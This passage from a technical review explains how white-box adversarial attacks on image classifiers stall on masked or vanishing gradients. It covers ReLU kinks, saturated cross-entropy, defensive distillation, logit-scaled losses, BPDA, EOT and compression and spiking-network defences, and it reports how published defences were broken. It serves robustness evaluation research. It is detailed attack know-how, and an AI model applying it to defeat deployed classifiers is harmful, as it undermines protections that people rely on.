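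ADV-ReLU is more selective. *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) identifies two ways the true gradient misleads an attacker who wants to raise the loss. In "wrong blocking", a unit is off but close to zero, and turning it on would raise the loss, but the backward pass discards its contribution. In "over transmission", a unit is barely on and the gradient favors lowering its value, but the unit will soon reach zero and stop having any effect. ADV-ReLU scores each kind of unit by its distance from zero and the size of the gradient that reaches it, then passes the gradient through the top 1% of the wrongly blocked units and blocks it at the top 1% of the over-transmitting units.

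At $(-3,0)$ the gradient through unit $v$ is wrongly blocked, and passing it back would start the attack moving. At the origin $v$ is also off, but turning it on would lower the loss. ADV-ReLU never passes back the gradient of a unit like this, so it would give FGSM no information about the kink ahead. Softplus would, because it passes back a share of every unit's gradient, whether that helps or harms the attacker.

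Liu and colleagues added ADV-ReLU to five attacks on five ImageNet networks and compared the average $L_2$ size of the perturbations for 1,000 images. With FGSM, the perturbations shrank by 0.3% to 18.7%. With the four iterative attacks, the changes were smaller, from a 7.9% reduction to a 1.3% increase. The only two increases came from the Carlini–Wagner attack, on VGG16 and ResNet-101. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two defects are more severe in those networks, but if so, one would expect the correction to help more. The method is also sensitive to its settings: on ResNet-101, letting through more than 0.5% of the wrongly blocked units sharply reduced the benefit.

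*Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (Yu and Gao, 2024) lets the attack optimise the activation pattern as well as the input. Each unit gets an extra variable between 0 and 1 that represents whether it should be on, and the attack updates these variables and the input together. Where a variable disagrees with the unit's actual state, the attack adds a penalty proportional to the input's distance from the boundary at which the unit would switch. The penalty's gradient therefore moves the input towards a neighbouring region that looks promising, even if the ordinary input gradient points elsewhere or is zero.

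On ordinarily trained networks, the method did about as well as PGD. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, it succeeded on 27.93% of images at a budget of 0.2, compared with 4.92% for PGD. That gap is far larger than those Lee and Chandrakasan or Li and colleagues found on robust networks, and region switching may not be the only cause. Yu and Gao ran PGD until it converged, but they do not report comparisons with many random restarts or with AutoAttack, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

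The method is also slow. Each step took about 17 times as long as a PGD step on MNIST and 13 times as long on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it took only about 6 times as long, but there Yu and Gao optimised only the last layer's pattern and treated the earlier layers as PGD does. A fairer comparison would give PGD the same computing time, which on MNIST would allow about 17 restarts for each run of the new attack.

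## Gradients that vanish because the loss is saturated

An attack can also stall far from any kink. The input gradient is the product of the logits' gradient with respect to the input and the loss's gradient with respect to the logits, and the second can round to zero even when the first is accurate. Lee and Chandrakasan's correction for losses close to zero addressed the second factor.

### Predicted probability minus label

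Writing the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits and differentiating gives

$$L=-Z_y+\log\sum_j e^{Z_j},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z_c}=p_c-[c=y],$$

where $[c=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $Z_c$ is $e^{Z_c}/\sum_j e^{Z_j}$, which is $p_c$, and the term $-Z_y$ subtracts 1 for the correct class only. These are the factors that weight the logits' gradients in the input-gradient formula given earlier. When the network is confident and correct, all these factors are close to zero.

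Multiplying both logits of the example network by 12 changes no decisions, so the adversarial examples stay the same. At the origin the logits are now 18 and 0, and the probability of the correct class is about $1.5\times10^{-8}$ below 1. The 32-bit numbers just below 1 are $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so this probability rounds to 1, and the computed factor for the correct class is exactly zero. The factor for the other class, $1.5\times10^{-8}$, does not round to zero, because 32-bit numbers are much denser near zero. But that class has a constant logit, whose gradient is zero. The computed input gradient is therefore exactly $(0,0)$, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

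The true gradient is about $(-3.7\times10^{-7},-1.8\times10^{-7})$, which 32-bit floating point can represent, but the computed gradient is zero because $p_y$ rounds to 1 before the subtraction $p_y-1$. The margin still has a gradient of $(24,12)$ here, whereas the logits themselves had a zero gradient at $(-3,0)$ in the original network. An evaluator can therefore tell the two failures apart by differentiating the margin as well as the loss.

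The result also depends on how the program writes the classifier. Logits of $6m$ and $-6m$ give the same probabilities as $12m$ and 0, but the wrong class's logit now varies, so its surviving factor gives half of the true gradient, with the correct signs. Subtracting the largest logit from all of them before the softmax changes the logits to 0 and $-12m$, and the backward pass then returns the full gradient.

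*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) analyses the loss in this last form, where the gradient vanishes only when the wrong-class probabilities underflow (become too small for the number format). The table gives both thresholds, and the first is for two classes.

| Precision | Logit gap at which $p_y-1$ rounds to zero | Logit gap at which the other probabilities underflow |
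|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| 32 bits | 17.3 | 103.3 |
| 64 bits | 37.4 | 744.4 |

Higher precision raises the logit gap at which the gradient vanishes, but some networks have gaps far beyond every threshold. Yu and Xu measured the gap between the two largest logits for a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets and found values in the thousands, up to about 25,000.

Batching can shrink the gradient further because standard libraries average the loss over a batch, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes weaker attacks to this division. In 16-bit floating point, a derivative of $10^{-6}$ is representable but rounds to zero after division by 128. Summing the loss instead avoids the problem.

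### Defensive distillation

The best-known case is defensive distillation, which *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed to protect any classifier. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit by $T$ before exponentiation.

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
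2. Record its output probabilities for every training image.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Because training divides the logits by 100, the second network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the absolute logits, which averaged 5.8 on an ordinary digit classifier and 482 on a distilled one. At temperature 1, most wrong-class probabilities and most gradients then round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Papernot and colleagues had already reported that gradients shrank by a factor of $10^{30}$, and offered this as the explanation for the defence's success. But multiplying the logits by a constant reduces that gradient without moving any decision boundary.

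In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also withstood FGSM. The same month, Carlini and Wagner broke the defense in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* by slightly changing the attack from the original evaluation, which alters a few pixels at a time. They differentiated the softmax output after dividing the logits by $T$, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Against the distilled network, the unmodified attack reached its chosen wrong label on 0.45% of digits, while the modified one did so on 96.4%, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels on average.

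Earlier attacks also failed for reasons other than zero gradients. A version of the pixel attack that used the logits directly had non-zero gradients, but it treated every change in a logit as equally important. It could reject a useful pixel because that pixel also raised the logit of a class that had no chance of being predicted, and larger logits made this worse.

Carlini and Wagner's later attacks replaced cross-entropy with a difference of logits. To reach a target class $t$, they minimise $\max_{i\ne t}Z_i-Z_t$ until it is no longer positive. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are $1$ and $-1$ however confident the network is, so they do not round to zero. Their algorithm using this loss achieved the 100% success rate against distilled networks. The average $L_2$ perturbation was larger for distilled networks than for ordinary ones (2.2 versus 1.76 on digits and 0.60 versus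 0.33 on CIFAR-10), so distillation had a small effect that did not come from rounding.

Dividing the logits by $T$ restored the gradients for L-BFGS, but FGSM still failed against distillation after the same correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Distillation's proponents conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade it, and proposed a variant.

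A difference of logits still scales with the logits, which can affect an attack that uses the gradient's size but not one that uses only its sign. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an evaluation whose PGD omitted the sign operation and succeeded only 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy at a budget of 0.1. The size of the cross-entropy gradient can vary by several orders of magnitude during an attack, while the size of the margin's gradient tends to stay within one order of magnitude.

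### Dividing the logits by a constant

An attacker can still use cross-entropy by shrinking the logits first. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD against the neural-level-sets network after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. When the logits were left unchanged (divided by 1), almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Shrinking the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

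The scaling constant is hard to choose. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) shows that accuracy under PGD changes clearly as the scale varies from $10^{-3}$ to $10^3$. Some networks may also need larger logits and others smaller ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) defeats the defence named in its title by multiplying the logits by 10. The paper attributes this to restoring the gradient, but in a network whose logits are already large, multiplying them would make saturation worse.

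A more likely explanation is that the scale of the logits changes how the cross-entropy gradient is weighted across the wrong classes. Suppose the correct logit leads the runner-up by 0.5 and eight other classes by 1. The runner-up then gets 17% of the gradient's total weight on wrong classes. If all the logits are multiplied by 10, it gets 95%. Small logits make the attack push towards all the wrong classes, while larger ones concentrate it on the nearest competitor, until the logits are so large that the gradient rounds to zero.

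No single constant suits every image either, and the gap changes as the attack proceeds. A defender can also change the scale on purpose. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a positive factor to mislead black-box attackers who read the scores. A white-box attacker who knows about the factor can remove it.

### Attacking towards a chosen class

A targeted attack raises $\log p_t$ for a chosen wrong class $t$. The derivative of $\log p_t$ is $1-p_t$ with respect to $Z_t$ and $-p_y$ with respect to the correct logit. These are about $1$ and $-1$ while the network is confidently correct. In the scaled example, the computed gradient is $-(24,12)$, and FGSM takes the same step as it did before the scaling. This loss saturates only once the network confidently predicts $t$, when the attack has already succeeded.

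The program has to compute $\log p_t$ directly from the logits, as library cross-entropy functions do. If it computes $p_t$ first, $p_t$ may round to zero before the program takes the logarithm. This rounding probably explains why L-BFGS stalled on distilled networks even though Carlini and Wagner's attacks were all targeted.

The remaining problem is which class to target when there are too many to try them all, and MALT is meant to improve that choice.

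### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein designed a loss that ignores the scale of the logits and needs no target. With the logits in decreasing order $Z_{(1)}\ge Z_{(2)}\ge Z_{(3)}\ge\dots$, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}} .$$

Multiplying every logit by 12 scales the loss's numerator and denominator equally, and a constant added to every logit cancels in both. The loss lies between $-1$ and 0 for a correctly classified input and is positive only when the prediction is wrong. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), the FAB attack, another part of AutoAttack, uses gradients of logit differences and, for a related reason, returns the same output for any positive rescaling of the logits.

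On 43 models, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the plain logit difference, and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the logit difference was up to 21% worse than DLR and at most 5% better.

An attack can raise the DLR loss without narrowing the margin. With logits of 10, 4 and 2, the loss is $-6/8=-0.75$. Lowering the third logit to $-4$ raises the loss to $-6/14=-0.43$ but brings the prediction no closer to changing. The loss also needs at least three classes.

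### Ballots, and a classifier with two classes

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, where they attacked networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. In their scenario, a dishonest printer adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that a scanner reads them as votes. They trained the networks with no defence, some on clear bubbles only and some on a set that also contained ambiguous marks. For each network, they ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that it classified correctly, and counted the images whose entire gradient was zero at the first step.

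| Network | Clear bubbles only: marked | Clear bubbles only: blank | With ambiguous marks: marked | With ambiguous marks: blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 500 | 0 | 498 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | 500 | 500 | 23 | 156 |

The middle row, for the network trained on clear bubbles, shows the asymmetry between the two factors. For blank bubbles, the probability of the correct class printed as 1.0, but the probability of the wrong class was about $10^{-21}$ on average, which was enough to keep every gradient from being zero. For marked bubbles, even the wrong-class probability was zero.

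Mahmood and colleagues traced the cause of zero gradients by hand, using two similar marks that ResNet-20 classified correctly. The mark with logits of 49.2 and $-48.6$, a gap of 97.8, had a zero gradient, while the mark with a gap of 36.6 had a nonzero one. They add that PyTorch by default lets graphics processors do some calculations in a faster format with about three significant decimal digits, which may make zero gradients more common. They did not test 64-bit arithmetic.

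The ratio loss could not be used unchanged because it needs a third logit and there were only two classes. Using the second logit instead would make the numerator and denominator equal for every correctly classified image, so the loss would always be $-1$ on those images. Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator, which is the logit difference again. This gives up the protection against rescaling, but the attack still worked.

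The effect was largest on ResNet-20. For the version trained on clear bubbles, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 100% even at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker substitute any image. With the logit difference, accuracy at that budget was zero. For the version trained with ambiguous marks, accuracy under cross-entropy rose from 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so this increase is a sign that the attack was failing. The logit difference reduced accuracy to zero at every budget.

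Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for this failure in 2020 on networks trained without explicit regularisation, although Mahmood and colleagues, writing later, believe they were the first to see it in undefended classifiers.

### Rescaling for every image at every step

Yu and Xu's MIFPE loss ("minimising the impact of floating-point errors") applies cross-entropy to all the logits after multiplying them by $T/\Delta$ at each step, where $\Delta$ is the current gap between the two largest logits and $T$ is close to 1. The gap that enters the softmax is then always about 1. The backward pass has to treat $\Delta$ as a constant, since with two classes the scaled gap would otherwise never change and its gradient would be zero. In the scaled example, MIFPE reduces the gap from 18 to 1, so the probability of the correct class becomes 0.73 and the gradient no longer vanishes.

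Yu and Xu attribute the improvement to both smaller rounding errors and the absence of underflow. Their measurements cast doubt on the role of rounding errors. They ran PGD at many values of $T$ in 16, 32 and 64 bits, and the accuracy curves were similar except for where underflow began. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in 64 bits than in 32, so if they were weakening the attack at small values of $T$, 64-bit arithmetic should have removed the effect. The attack's division of effort among wrong classes does not depend on precision and would explain the pattern better. In another experiment, they deliberately used underflow to remove all but the largest few logits from the gradient. The attack grew stronger as more logits contributed, which is also an argument against losses that use only two or three logits.

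### Relative error in four cases

Yu and Xu chose $T=1$ by experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive the best value by finding the scale that minimizes rounding error relative to the gradient. They take the largest possible rounding error as fixed, at $2^{-23}$ for 32 bits, so the best scale maximizes the factor multiplying the important logit differences. Let $c=t/\Delta$ be the scale, where $t$ is the gap after scaling, and let $p_{(1)}$ be the highest probability after scaling.

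| Attack | Stage | Factor to maximise | As the scale grows, the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Not yet successful | $c\,(1-p_{(1)})$ | Peaks, then falls towards zero |
| Untargeted | Already successful | $c\,p_{(1)}$ | Keeps rising |
| Targeted | Not yet successful | $c\,(p_{(1)}-p_t)$ | Keeps rising |
| Targeted | Already successful | $c\,(1-p_{(1)})$ | Peaks, then falls towards zero |

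Large logits therefore make the gradient vanish for a failing untargeted attack but not for a failing targeted one. If the factor keeps rising with the scale, underflow limits how large the scale can be. If the factor peaks, the best scale depends on all the logits. The resulting loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes the scale before every step.

For two classes, the factor in the first case is $t/(1+e^t)$ divided by $\Delta$. The numerator, $t/(1+e^t)$, peaks at 0.278 when $t$ is about 1.28. At $t=18$, the unscaled gap in the example, it is about $3\times10^{-7}$. MIFPE's choice of $t=1$ gives 0.269, which is within 4% of the peak, so T-MIFPE can improve on it only slightly for two classes.

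Yu and colleagues compared the losses by measuring the robust accuracy of five CIFAR-10 defences under 100 steps of PGD with momentum, with AutoAttack for reference.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Uncovering limits (largest network) | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
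| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

Cross-entropy collapses, by 39 points, only on the network with gaps in the thousands. The plain logit difference does as well there as either of the newer losses. On three of the other four defences, MIFPE gains about 2 points over cross-entropy and comes within 0.4 points of AutoAttack, which uses at least 49 times as many steps.

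T-MIFPE never improves on MIFPE by as much as 0.2 points on any model in the full comparison, and it is slightly worse on both ImageNet models. All these tests used untargeted attacks, so the theory's predictions for targeted attacks remain untested. For the MMA-trained network, every loss leaves accuracy more than 7 points higher than AutoAttack does, so saturation cannot be the main reason that PGD overestimates that network's robustness.

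## Operations without a useful derivative, and substitute gradients

Differentiating the margin instead of the loss works only if the logits have a nonzero gradient with respect to the input. Some classifiers put the input through an operation that is flat almost everywhere, such as rounding, so every loss has a zero gradient.

### Rounding compared with ReLU

ReLU and rounding both have isolated points with no derivative, but they differ everywhere else.

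| Operation | Derivative at almost every input | At the remaining points |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 when on, 0 when off | The slope jumps |
| Rounding to a grid | 0 | The value jumps |
| Thresholding (1 above a cut-off, 0 below) | 0 | The value jumps |
| JPEG compression | 0 | The value jumps |

JPEG belongs with rounding because it describes each small block of pixels by a set of frequency coefficients and rounds them to whole numbers.

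Suppose a defender rounds both inputs of the example network to the nearest multiple of 0.1. At the origin, the backward pass multiplies the gradient of the margin, $(2,1)$, by the derivative of rounding, which is zero, so it returns $(0,0)$ and PGD never moves. This gradient is correct, because moving either input by less than 0.05 leaves the output unchanged. Rounding also satisfies the piecewise-analytic condition under which automatic differentiation is correct at almost every input. But the gradient is useless to the attack, because it only describes changes smaller than 0.05 and the attack takes steps of 0.4.

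If the backward pass treats rounding as the identity function, whose derivative is 1, it returns $(2,1)$ again. With a budget of 1 and steps of 0.4, PGD then visits the same points as it did without rounding, because their coordinates are all multiples of 0.1, and reaches a margin of $-0.9$ at the third step. Rounding does provide a little robustness, since the smallest $L_\infty$ perturbation that changes the prediction grows from 0.5 to 0.55. An evaluator who trusted the zero gradient would have concluded that no perturbation changes the prediction.

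### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. Examples include the saturated loss of defensive distillation and networks that learn misleading gradients during training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that are built in a way that always causes masking, whether or not the designer intended it. They distinguish three kinds.

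- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Rounding is an example.
- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices that the classifier makes each time it runs, so the gradient from one run may not suit the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times. The backward pass then multiplies so many Jacobians that the result shrinks towards zero or grows without limit.

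### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which replaces the derivative of the troublesome operation and nothing else.

1. Choose a differentiable function that gives similar outputs to the operation. For a preprocessor that returns roughly what it receives, the identity will often do.
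2. Run the real classifier forwards, including the real operation.
3. Run the backward pass as usual, but use the derivative of the similar function when it reaches the operation.
4. Take an attack step and check the real classifier's prediction at the new point.

If $g$ is the preprocessor, $f$ the classifier behind it and $\hat x$ the current input, the identity version is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

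The right-hand side is the classifier's gradient at the preprocessed input, which is what the classifier receives. The softplus correction for ReLU applies the same method to an operation that already has a derivative.

Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence, needs a different substitute because its output does not resemble its input. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry with the amount by which the pixel exceeds that entry's level, or with zero if it does not.

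The substitute belongs only in the backward pass. An attack that also used the substitute in the forward pass would search for adversarial examples of a different classifier. In the example network without rounding, the point $(-0.54,-0.44)$ has a margin of $-0.02$ and is adversarial. The defended network rounds it to $(-0.5,-0.4)$, where the margin is 0.1, and classifies it correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them.

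BPDA can fail when the substitute poorly matches the operation it replaces. Suppose the defender's preprocessor rounds both inputs and flips their signs, and the first layer's weights change sign to compensate. The classifier makes the same decisions as with rounding alone, but the identity substitute now gives the gradient $(-2,-1)$, and PGD moves away from the adversarial examples. The substitute $-x$ would give $(2,1)$, and the attack would work. Even a good substitute gives slightly wrong steps, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with true gradients.

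Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) try to exploit this weakness in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*. Their preprocessors change the image substantially and at random without changing the label, so $g(x)$ is no longer close to $x$. They report that attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds. This is evidence against the identity substitute but not every substitute, since an attacker can also train a network to imitate the preprocessor.

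An attack can itself create a zero gradient. The method in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) saves time by reusing some layers' outputs from the previous attack step. PyTorch passes no gradient back through the reused layers, so the method computes a substitute by multiplying by the transpose of the layer's matrix.

### Randomness and long loops

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with stochastic gradients. If the classifier applies a random transformation $t$ to its input, the attack maximises the average loss over $t$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

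$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big].$$

In practice, the attack averages the gradients of several random runs before each step. Suppose a defence shifts $x_2$ in the example network by $+0.8$ or $-0.8$ with equal probability. At the origin, a single run gives a margin gradient of either $(2,1)$ or $(2,-5)$, so PGD lowers or raises $x_2$ at random. The average is $(2,-2)$, so the attack consistently raises $x_2$.

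Athalye and colleagues handle vanishing and exploding gradients by reparameterisation. Suppose $g$ runs a long loop that moves the input to the nearest image of some restricted kind. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs are already of that kind, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and searches over $z$ instead of $x$. The loop then leaves its input unchanged, so the attack needs only the gradient of $f(h(z))$.

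### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

| Defence | Dataset | Obstacle to the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
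|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Thresholding | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG | ImageNet | Rounding and randomness | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Classed as shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Long computation | 9% |
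| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Long computation | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the datasets and budgets differ. For defences whose designers recommended adding adversarial training, the table shows results without it.

These figures were often far below the designers' own. The designers had claimed 46% accuracy for PixelDefend and more than 60% for the strongest input transformations. Random resizing had kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack, and they had called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible. EOT reduced that accuracy to zero, even when an image counted as broken only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten of ten trials.

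Local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure for detecting adversarial examples, is a weaker example of obfuscated gradients than the others. Its proposers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence. Adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier evaded detection if the classifier misclassified them with high enough confidence, so the attack needed neither BPDA nor EOT.

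Attacks only partially broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Adversarial examples exist among the generator's own images, so a perfect version of the defence would have 0% accuracy under attack. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, which disrupted these examples. A second attack using BPDA succeeded on 45% of images.

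Thermometer encoding also made adversarial training less effective. The designers had reported 80% accuracy for the two combined, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The combined model had been trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a strong one.

### Warning signs of a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of the model's gradients, and caution that these may not cover every case.

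| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack is stuck or badly configured | Which of the two it is, since too small a step size has the same effect |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attack missed adversarial examples | That both attacks are strong, if there is no gap |
| An unlimited budget leaves some accuracy | The attack is failing, since it could substitute any image | That the attack is strong at small budgets, if accuracy does reach zero |
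| Random sampling finds examples that gradients missed | The gradient attack missed them | That none exist, if sampling finds none |
| A larger budget does not increase success | The attack is failing, since the larger budget contains the smaller one | That the measured accuracy is close to the true one, if success does increase |

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone broke the defense. Adversarial examples made for another model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

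A sign can also be misleading if the evaluator compares the wrong quantity. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked the object detector EMS-YOLO. Ten steps of PGD reduced its mean average precision, the standard accuracy measure for detectors, from 0.528 to 0.042. Auto-PGD with 100 steps, normally the stronger attack, reduced it only to 0.056. Kang and Baek argue that the gradients were still informative. The attack was minimising the detector's total confidence, not its precision, and by a related measure, the share of detections removed, Auto-PGD was far stronger, at 89% compared with 29% for PGD. Evaluators should therefore compare attacks on the quantity they optimise. The finding concerns a single model, and three other detectors of the same general type did not behave this way.

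Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) automated some of this checking in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They define six indicators that detect problems while an attack runs and pair them with fixes, which they tested on more than 15 models in three application areas. Such checks can reveal a broken attack, but even when they find no problem, a better substitute gradient might still succeed.

### Image compression as a defence

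JPEG compression was among the transformations that attacks defeated in 2018. Newer defences use neural networks to compress images. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested several in *Keep It Real*, placing each in front of an ImageNet classifier. The table shows accuracy under ten steps of PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The last column uses a small neural network that they trained to imitate the compressor.

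| Compressor | No attack | Gradient through the compressor | Identity substitute | Trained substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

For JPEG, the third column uses a smoothed version of the compressor, since the original has no useful gradient.

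Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. PGD with Hyperprior's true gradients had no effect, while an attack that ignored the compressor reduced accuracy to 48.76%. Replacing the gradient with random noise gave about the same accuracy as using it. The trained substitute broke the defence almost completely.

For HiFiC and CRDR, the true gradient was the best of the three. These compressors are designed for realism, so they generate plausible detail to replace what compression removed. Their output can therefore differ considerably from the input, which may explain why the identity substitute does so badly.

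Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides robustness and not just gradient masking, partly because a long attack with a large budget defeats every compressor they tested this way except Hyperprior. But the ten-step results overstate the benefit. At 4/255, high-realism CRDR's accuracy fell from 36.10% after 10 steps to 19.22% after 400, while the low-realism version's fell from 16.24% to 7.68%. The high-realism version still leads, though it starts 16 points ahead on unaltered images.

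The remaining 19% is only an upper bound, and there is some reason to expect a better attack to lower it. The loss around an image varies about six times as much with this compressor as without it, and at 16/255 attacks using the trained substitute sometimes worked better than attacks using the true gradient. Räber and colleagues also placed the compressor in front of 11 classifiers that already had robust training, and it lowered accuracy in every case.

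### Spiking networks

In a spiking neural network, thresholding happens at every unit. Each unit accumulates its inputs over several time steps and outputs 1 when the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. Even training requires a substitute gradient, which this field calls a surrogate gradient. A common choice is

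$$g(x)=\frac{\alpha}{2\left[1+\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right)^2\right]},$$

where $x$ is the distance from the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the curve is. With $\alpha=2$, the slope is 1 at the threshold and 0.09 at a distance of 1. With $\alpha=10$, the slopes are 5 and 0.02. A sharp curve is closer to the real step but gives most units almost no gradient. According to *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), a flat curve has the opposite problem, because its gradient no longer reflects how the loss changes.

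The trained network does not use the surrogate to classify an image, so an attacker can choose a different one. Evaluators have often reused the surrogate from training, which may give more useful gradients for the weights than for the input. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compares seven surrogates, each used only in the backward pass, and finds that the choice has a large effect on attack success. The worst surrogate varied between experiments. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) therefore tries a set of surrogates on each network until an attack succeeds.

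In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) choose the substitute gradient's sharpness $\alpha$ separately for each unit, time step and image. They measure how far the gradient has vanished at distance $x$ from the threshold by $G$, the area under the substitute gradient between $-x$ and $x$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ grows. Because $G$ is concave, its average over an attack cannot exceed its value at the average distance. They therefore set $\alpha$ to a constant divided by the unit's average distance, which keeps the average of $G$ within a chosen limit. For a limit of 0.87, the constant is about 3.1. The attack updates the average distance as it runs.

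In attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, all using the same optimiser, the surrogate gradient from training fooled the network 75.11% of the time. Using the best single sharpness for all units raised this to 84.04%, and the adaptive surrogate raised it to 88.44%, so about two thirds of the gain came from tuning that single sharpness for the attack. Against a network with a different type of spiking unit, the adaptive surrogate raised the success rate from 78.62% to 98.56%, so almost all of its apparent robustness disappeared. An older method did slightly better than the adaptive surrogate when the network encoded images as random spikes.

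Wang and colleagues also found that attack success kept rising slightly even after 1,000 steps, whereas earlier comparisons had used ten. These results weaken the evidence for defences that only pass the usual checks. *MPD-SGR* (2025) reports that its defence for spiking networks passed tests for three of the warning signs: one-step attacks beating iterative ones, success not growing with the perturbation budget, and random sampling finding adversarial examples. A defence could pass all three tests when attacked with a mediocre surrogate gradient, even if the attack missed many adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues did not test this defence.

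### AI agents that break defences

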